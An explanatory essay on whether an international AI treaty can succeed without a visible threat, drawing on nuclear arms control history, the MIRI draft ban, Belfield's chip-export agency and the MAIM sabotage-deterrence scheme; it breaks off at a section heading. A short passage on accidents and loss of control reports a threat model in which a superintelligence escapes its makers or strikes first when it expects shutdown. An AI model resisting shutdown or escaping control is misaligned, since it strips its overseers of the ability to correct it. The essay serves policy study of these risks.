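# Can binding international governance of AI development succeed without a visible threat to deter?

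## What is the argument that an AI treaty needs a visible threat?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules that states agree on for how companies and governments build and use AI systems. Most of these rules are voluntary so far. Some researchers and campaigners want a treaty that goes much further, either limiting the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or banning superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks). They usually model it on nuclear arms control. In arms control, rivals agree to limit the military capabilities they have, make or use, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did during the Cold War.

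Sceptics reply that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a visible threat, which AI doesn't present. Both had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, and each knew whose bombs to worry about. Without such a threat, the sceptics say, no government will accept binding limits on a technology it wants.

### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. States limit a technology that is valuable to them only when they fear it.
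2. They fear what they have seen it do.
3. Nobody has seen advanced AI cause a catastrophe.
4. A ban on superintelligence works only if it comes before anyone builds one.
5. Therefore states will not bind themselves in time.

The argument relies heavily on timing. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970. A ban on superintelligence would have to take effect before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, proposes a treaty but draws the same contrast. The NPT contains a threat that already exists, while their draft is meant to prevent one.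 They argue for acting early because nobody can predict at what scale of training a model becomes dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police its use as well as the training of new ones, which is far more intrusive.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper came out, Scher (2025) conceded that AI is "not yet universally seen as dangerous", unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Soviet reactor explosion at Chernobyl would get world leaders to act on AI safety. In August 2026, the historian Timothy Garton Ash reported in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that experts in Silicon Valley expected an extraordinary takeoff in AI within a couple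 of years. If they are right, governments have little time to learn from experience.

Many people accept part of this argument but draw the opposite conclusion. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement says political will might come from a crisis or near miss, a groundswell of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. Scher and his co-authors admit that the will does not exist today. They disagree with the sceptics mostly about premise 2, whether argument and evidence can frighten a government as effectively as a ruined city can. The argument also depends heavily on the word "only" in premise 1, because a state might accept limits for some other reason, such as access to something it wants to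 buy.

### Three things people mean by "visible threat"

The phrase covers three separate things, and the argument sounds stronger than it is, or weaker, when they run together.

*Demonstrated harm* is undisputed damage that a technology has already caused. Hiroshima is the nuclear example. An AI example would be a blackout across several countries that investigators on every side traced to an AI system.

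An *identifiable adversary* is a known state, with a known capability, that another state can threaten. For American planners in the Cold War, this was the Soviet Union and its missiles. In AI, the obvious candidate is China for Washington and the United States for Beijing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But they worry most about a system that escapes its makers' control. Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too.

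An *observable violation* is a breach of an agreement that other parties can detect in time to respond. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, but underground tests were difficult to detect in 1963, so negotiators left them out of that year's test ban. With AI, other parties can detect a data centre holding 100,000 advanced chips by its size and power draw, but satellite images would not show that a researcher had found a cheaper way to train a model.

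Demonstrated harm and an adversary can each exist without the other. Russell's Chernobyl would be demonstrated harm without an adversary, because a reactor accident is not an attack. Conversely, two rivals can watch each other closely over a weapon that neither has ever used. The premises above concern harm, but a threat "to deter" also implies an adversary, because deterrence means preventing an act by convincing someone that it would leave them worse off than refraining.

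### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement is a treaty that creates legal obligations for states, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Its practical value depends on whether the parties can monitor one another, what happens to a party that cheats, and how easily a party can leave. Leaving is often quite easy. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty was of unlimited duration.

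In a declaration, by contrast, governments state an intention without taking on a legal duty. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capability. The staged plan that Scher and colleagues sketch for the United States and China uses all of these. It opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The two governments then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems, and give advance notice of large training runs. These first two stages don't restrict what either government can train. The governments negotiate limits only in the third stage and put a formal agreement into effect in the fourth.

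### How frontier AI is made, and where a treaty could bite

Frontier AI starts with specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world produce the key component. AI companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres. One H100, the Nvidia chip that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them needs about as much power as a town of 50,000 homes.

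The next step is training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well on its data. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand and can't say beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do, but they can estimate roughly how much arithmetic training will take. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a figure of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and 10,000 times as many for its successor GPT-4.

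After training, the company runs the model for its customers, often millions of them, and may train it further for particular purposes. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, and no government can realistically recall it.

An AI model's ability depends on the methods used to build it as well as on compute, the computing power used to train or run it. Researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a treaty froze the permitted amount of training compute while research continued at that pace, a training run at the limit after five years would achieve what takes 243 (3⁵) times as much compute today.

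A treaty could restrict the making and sale of chips, the size and location of data centres, training runs, research into better methods, or the use of finished models. Most proposals concentrate on the hardware because chips and large data centres involve only a handful of companies and some very large buildings, while almost anyone with an internet connection can use a model.

### The MIRI draft: a halt led by the United States and China

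The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version of a ban. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and other states would join them. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The numerical limits are these:

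- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no one may carry out a training run.
- **Above 10²³ FLOP:** no one may carry out further training on a model that predates the agreement.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers must report a new training run in advance, with its code and data, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both consent in writing.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no permission.
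- **More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent:** owners must keep any such cluster in a declared and monitored facility. States have 120 days to bring this about.

These limits are low. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the prohibited amount of computation, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows where the danger begins, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

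The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore train small models unobserved, using 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

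The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models, and the Technical Body could make exceptions for applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

To verify compliance, the plan combines on-site monitoring with interviews of researchers, protection for whistleblowers and the two powers' own intelligence services. A party can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling for it. But the Council has to approve the visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, required only a simple majority of a fifteen-member council.

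If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member state may sabotage or bomb facilities where it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, and the other members promise in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues did not readily find a withdrawal condition this demanding in past treaties.

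### Belfield's proposal: supervised development in exchange for chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would let frontier AI development continue under supervision. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and promotes nuclear energy. The new agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, check that companies and facilities meet them, and help member states share in the technology's benefits.

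A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant, much as NPT members restrict exports of nuclear material to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks this could work because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state that loses access cannot rely on a stockpile for long. There are also few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control. He expects governments to join partly because they share a concern about the risks and partly because they want to keep buying chips. Access to chips would be a reason to join even for a government that did not fear the risks.

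China would probably not join at the start. Belfield attributes this to its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls on chips, and Western worries about espionage. The agreement would offer China renewed access to advanced chips if it accepted verification. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme also assumes progress at the frontier will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. If better algorithms, or training distributed across many small sites, broke that link, he writes, the case for these institutions would be much weaker. Even if the link holds, he thinks building them may take years or decades. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for its inspections.

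## What could deterrence act on in AI development?

The sceptics take their idea of a threat from nuclear deterrence, which works by influencing decisions. Schaub (2009) describes a government comparing what it expects from defying the threat with what it expects from complying.

A little algebra helps here. Suppose a government thinks that some forbidden act has a probability *p* of succeeding, that success would be worth *B*, and that the attempt would cost it *C* either way. Refraining is worth *V*. Then it refrains if

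*pB* − *C* < *V*

A rival can bring this about by denial, which lowers *p* or *B* (for example, by making a target harder to destroy), or by punishment, which raises *C* by threatening retaliation. It can also offer assurance, a credible promise not to punish or exploit a state that refrains, which keeps *V* from falling. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books shaped the theory, explained the need for assurance in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes he will be safe if he stops.

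If *B* is 100, *p* is 50%, *C* is 10 and *V* is 30, defiance is worth 40, which is more than *V*, so the government goes ahead. Cutting *p* to 30% lowers the value of defiance to 20, which is enough to stop it. But if *B* is 1,000, *p* has to fall below 4%. Some governments may come to value superintelligence very highly, which is much of the reason its development is hard to deter.

### What a threat needs in order to work

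In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis draws a checklist of conditions from the deterrence literature. The forbidden act must require crossing a red line. The deterrer must be able to monitor that line, explain where it is, and respond if it is crossed, and must be willing to accept the consequences of responding. The response must do the other government more harm than the act would bring it benefit, and that government must weigh consequences when it decides. The checklist doesn't include assurance, though Abecassis recommends studying it.

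Red lines are often too vague. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* advised American planners to stop talking about "malign influence" and say exactly which actions they wanted to prevent. Deterrence by punishment also depends on attribution, because a government can't punish an attacker it can't identify, whereas strong defences work whoever the attacker is. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) makes this case for deterrence by denial, and adds that a state can demonstrate its defences in exercises more easily than it can prove its willingness to retaliate.

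Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, points out that denial works badly when a state loses little by trying, because it may then act even if its chances are tiny. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most cognitive tasks, a step short of superintelligence. Mueller also warns against neglecting assurance. Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse.

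### Why nuclear deterrence also needed arms control

Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well. Deterrence depends on a second-strike force, which can devastate an attacker even after a surprise attack, usually because some of its weapons are on submarines at sea. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list what makes the threat effective. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, and the retaliatory force will almost certainly survive and get through. Both sides understand all this beforehand. Will is the harder condition to meet, because a government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying someone else's. Mueller answers that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter when the loss would be catastrophic.

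Strategists still disagree about how dependable deterrence is. Ford (2026) describes a long-running divide in American thinking between "easy" and "difficult" deterrence, and places Schelling on the "easy" side, which thought the requirements for stability were simple to meet.

The red line in this system is using the weapons, though Wildeford and Delaney note that for countries the NPT doesn't recognise as nuclear powers, it is building the bomb. The Soviet Union could build thousands of warheads without provoking an American strike, so something other than deterrence had to govern the size and type of the arsenals. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came and cheaper to prepare for. They saw it as a complement to deterrence. If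 each side's missiles are vulnerable to attack, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war, and an agreement can weaken that reason. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation.

A limit on AI development is closer to a limit on building warheads than to a ban on launching them, so it matters which act a government is trying to deter.

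### An attack carried out with AI

States already deter attacks, and that deterrence extends to attacks carried out with AI. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That threat applies whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the RAND collection that AGI won't let any state escape nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once, using a plan it could never test on the real target. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off outside networks. If Fearon is right, existing arsenals already deter the worst thing one state could do to another with AI.

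Attribution is a problem, though. A government can tell who bombed it, but Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. Mueller thinks this helps attackers less than it seems to, because an attack small enough to deny will probably have limited effects too.

Punishment works worst against individuals. Fearon writes that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He thinks governments may have a common interest in controlling such capabilities, as Washington and Moscow eventually did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects monitoring to be much harder because the same research has enormous civilian benefits. So the case for agreement is strongest where no identifiable adversary exists to threaten.

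### Cheating on a treaty

A treaty gives states a defined act to deter, in place of a general fear of what a rival is doing. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above the limit is a breach whatever its purpose, and so is a large undeclared cluster of chips. The draft also relies on denial, since a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow to reach the prohibited scale. Serious cheating therefore requires a larger cluster, which inspectors or spies have a better chance of finding.

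Punishing a breach is harder, at least when the violator is the United States or China. Either could veto the Executive Council's measures against itself, so the other would have to rely on its own threats. The most believable would be to leave the treaty and start training again. Mueller observes that some threats are credible without reinforcement because carrying them out is in a country's interest once it has been attacked. The same seems true here, since a government that gave up frontier AI reluctantly would need little persuading to resume. But the threat deters only if the compliant country could still catch up. A violator with a six-month lead might not worry about it if its AI systems had begun to improve themselves.

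Assurance is easier to provide under a treaty than without one. A government that stays within the limits can show inspectors its compliance and has some evidence that its rival is complying too.

### Accidents and loss of control

Deterrence can't directly prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. The operators at Chernobyl already wanted to avoid an explosion, and a threat of punishment couldn't have strengthened that wish. The same applies to a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, since the makers would be among the victims.

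Threatening the superintelligence itself looks no more promising. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people trying to control a superintelligence determined to resist to small children trying to control an adult. They also see a danger in trying, because if people fear that an AI is about to gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to shut it down, both may have a reason to strike first.

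But accidents usually follow from choices. The Chernobyl operators had switched off safety systems to run a test, and a regulator or a rival can deter that kind of choice. AI companies make similar choices. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, wrote in the RAND collection that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better testing methods and the rest to competition, because companies kept releasing models with flaws they knew about or could easily have found. He also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

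Legal penalties could discourage this within a country. Between countries, one government would have to make another's gamble too costly.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to deter states from trying to dominate AI on their own. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, if a state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every government would expect this, none would make the attempt.

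In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in reply to critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even cancelling out their nuclear forces. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even allies would have reason to worry, since the state might lose control of its superintelligence.

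They also argue that rivals can act on these fears. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and too hot to bury easily. In 2025 most AI companies had poor security, and all depended on a fragile supply chain. Protecting everything would take a lot of time and effort, and a company that tried would find it harder to compete.

The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. The milder ones serve partly to show how seriously a government takes the matter and to give its rival a chance to back down.

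Hendrycks and his co-authors think that something like this will happen by default, so they suggest ways to make it less dangerous. They want governments to agree on what counts as escalation, keep discussing where the red lines are, build data centres in remote places and avoid drastically hardening them against attack. They also want inspections that can distinguish a destabilising project from an ordinary AI service. Like the 1972 limits on missile defence, leaving data centres exposed keeps both sides vulnerable, which discourages either from trying to win. The aim is to delay destabilising superintelligence projects, and the conflict they would cause, for some years, until states can move to a more stable form of deterrence that they can verify.

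Although its name echoes MAD, MAIM deters by threatening to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja liken it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Attribution matters less than in nuclear deterrence because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent whether or not the victim can tell who did it.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three claims and gives his own odds for each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead.

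1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China interferes enough to delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that every step goes right. They are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the overall chance can be low even if each step is more likely than not.

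### Can rivals see how close a project is?

Much of the criticism concerns visibility. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government counting chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by what it had achieved with relatively little hardware. Arnold worries that Washington might launch a needless attack after seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, or might miss a new method that put China decisively ahead. Closer spying would help, but it would also provoke the other side, which could never be sure whether the spies were watching its work or stealing it.

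Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without MAIM. They also say that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and respond. Delaney adds that American companies' weak security should let China follow their technical work fairly closely, though he thinks the consequences of that work will be much harder to predict.

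The reply is fair, but a government still needs evidence before it attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line it can't yet see. The government could instead threaten something else its rival values, but he calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

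Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, agrees that uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks governments are most likely to misread each other during the long, uncertain period before AGI, so quick progress that others can observe might be safer than slow progress in secret. Brundage's evidence on testing is a reason against moving quickly. But Kreps also wants shared indicators, such as the amount of compute a project uses, which would help at any pace.

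### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would act if American companies moved towards superintelligence gradually. No single step would look worth a war, which strategists call the problem of salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja do name one threshold, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. But Abecassis notes that each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last, so the change has no clear starting date. By the time it is obvious, there may be little time left to respond. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages were arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering in AI development.

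In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet the uncertainty probably restrains Russia.

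Everyone would notice a national blackout or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace, and would recognise it as hostile. AI research lacks such an obvious signal, since a company that hands over a bit more of its research to AI each month is doing what its competitors do. Abecassis would therefore move the line back to advanced chip-making or to large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also bring MAIM close to the kind of treaty that his MIRI colleagues have drafted.

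### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Even a government that saw its rival approaching the line would have to attack a nuclear power to stop it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also fears that such a threat would make both governments almost paranoid about each other and ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war over an activity that looks harmless, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

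Beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the American government should react to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Mueller concludes from this sort of danger that a country in the lead should avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces.

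Sabotage might also achieve too little to be worth the risk. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development. He had yet to see even physical strikes stop it. A modest fall in the chance of success won't deter a determined government that thinks it could win world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping everyone. A state that presses on has to spend money on protection, and it reveals its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They also expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take a middle position in *Against racing to AGI*. They agree that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it permanently, but they see this as an advantage because both sides would slow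 down instead of speeding up. However, if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Two more recent RAND proposals try to deter attacks on AI projects instead of the projects themselves. Mazarr points out that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep roughly level with each other, and make their societies and infrastructure harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and is explicitly not meant to restrict the pace of AI.

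These plans may well make war less likely, but they leave loss of control mostly to technical safety work. They also conflict with MAIM, because a state can't thoroughly protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals.

### Coercion as a reason to negotiate

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new agreement but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They don't present MAIM as a permanent alternative to a treaty. They expect governments to accept inspections because an all-out race in which no one could see their rivals' progress would be worse for everyone. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a deal. But he and Wildeford warn that American politicians might treat any such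 deal as giving in to blackmail.

Coercion looks more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement. On its own, it gives neither side a clear limit, a reliable view of the other's projects, or much confidence that restraint will be mutual. Governments would have to work those out together, which may also be difficult. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection, doubt that states would accept inspections intrusive enough to control AI itself.

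MAIM answers part of the sceptics' argument. A government that does not fear superintelligence can still fear a missile strike by a rival that does. But at least one government must fear superintelligence enough to make the threat without having seen a disaster. Mazarr found little sign of such fear in Washington or Beijing. American officials assumed that they were ahead and would stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, but by then the two governments would have very little time to negotiate.

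## Did visible danger produce the nuclear treaties?

Sceptics' main evidence is nuclear history, in which governments saw the destruction of Hiroshima and later signed treaties. But the first worldwide restriction on nuclear tests came 18 years after the bombing, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles came 27 years after it. The most ambitious plan for control, which the United States proposed while the shock was fresh, had failed by the end of 1946.

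### The Baruch Plan

A few scientists wanted international control before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a coming arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project, but they ignored him. After Hiroshima, similar ideas became American policy within months. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a November 1945 plan in which governments would first share scientific information and then open their facilities to inspection, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of it in December. He had taken a harder line until he found that having the bomb didn't help him negotiate with the Soviets.

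A group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked out the details. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for a bomb. No one else would be allowed to run such a plant, so anyone who found one outside the Authority's control would know at once that it was illegal.

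Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had picked as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, which appears in full in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), had these main terms:

- The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that might endanger world security, and would inspect and license the rest.
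- One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto.

Baruch justified the last term by saying that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left no time for a long debate about what to do.

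Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that Gromyko would discuss enforcement only after that and insisted on keeping the veto.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union show foreigners its uranium deposits while the Americans kept their weapons. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted them to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's plan would have made the Americans disarm before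 anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The public quarrel was mostly about the veto, which Wallace and others thought irrelevant because the other powers could go to war with a great power that broke the treaty, whatever the voting rules were.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to solve this. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but probably to make the Soviet position look more reasonable. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up on a bomb. Many American officials saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" and expected to keep their monopoly for years. The nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud notes in Asterisk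 that in 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

The clearest demonstration of harm in the history of weapons was not enough to bring about international control. It also hindered control by showing governments how much the bomb was worth. Zaidi and Dafoe write that its use led the Soviet Union to speed up its programme and Britain to restart its own. Baruch told the delegates that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb". Public attention was also slipping. That same month, ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) was already discussing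 how to keep the question before the public.

### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. By then the American monopoly had been gone for four years, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb. The danger was greater than in 1946, but the proposal was much more modest. The resulting agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. It dealt only with civilian nuclear technology and did not limit any country's weapons.

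Fear of the bomb was only part of the reason for creating the International Atomic Energy Agency. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, writes that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw public attention away from its military side and shape the new international order. Some people involved early on thought they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading. The accompanying American programme, Atoms for Peace, may have helped the bomb spread. Robichaud notes that trade in civilian technology sped up the building of plants that could make bomb fuel.

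### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

Nuclear testing soon produced its own victims. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. A month later, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing. By the end of the decade, scientists were finding radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and children's teeth.

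The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a test ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked. The talks stalled over inspections. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States soon followed.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 seems to have broken the deadlock. The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. This treaty fits the sceptics' argument better than any other, because the harm was real, the adversary was obvious, and the crisis had badly frightened both leaders.

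Moscow had also fallen out with Beijing, and both superpowers hoped a test ban would make it harder for China, which was about to test its first bomb, to become a nuclear power. Both had just finished large series of tests in the atmosphere. They never agreed on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. The Americans had come down to seven a year and the Soviets had offered three at most, so the treaty left out underground tests, the kind the inspections were meant to detect.

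The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with the danger people could see. Fallout declined sharply, but both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. China and France refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. The Cuban missile crisis had probably also made Soviet leaders more determined to catch up in long-range missiles, which they did within about eight years. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly ban whatever had caused it without restricting the race for more capable systems.

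### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

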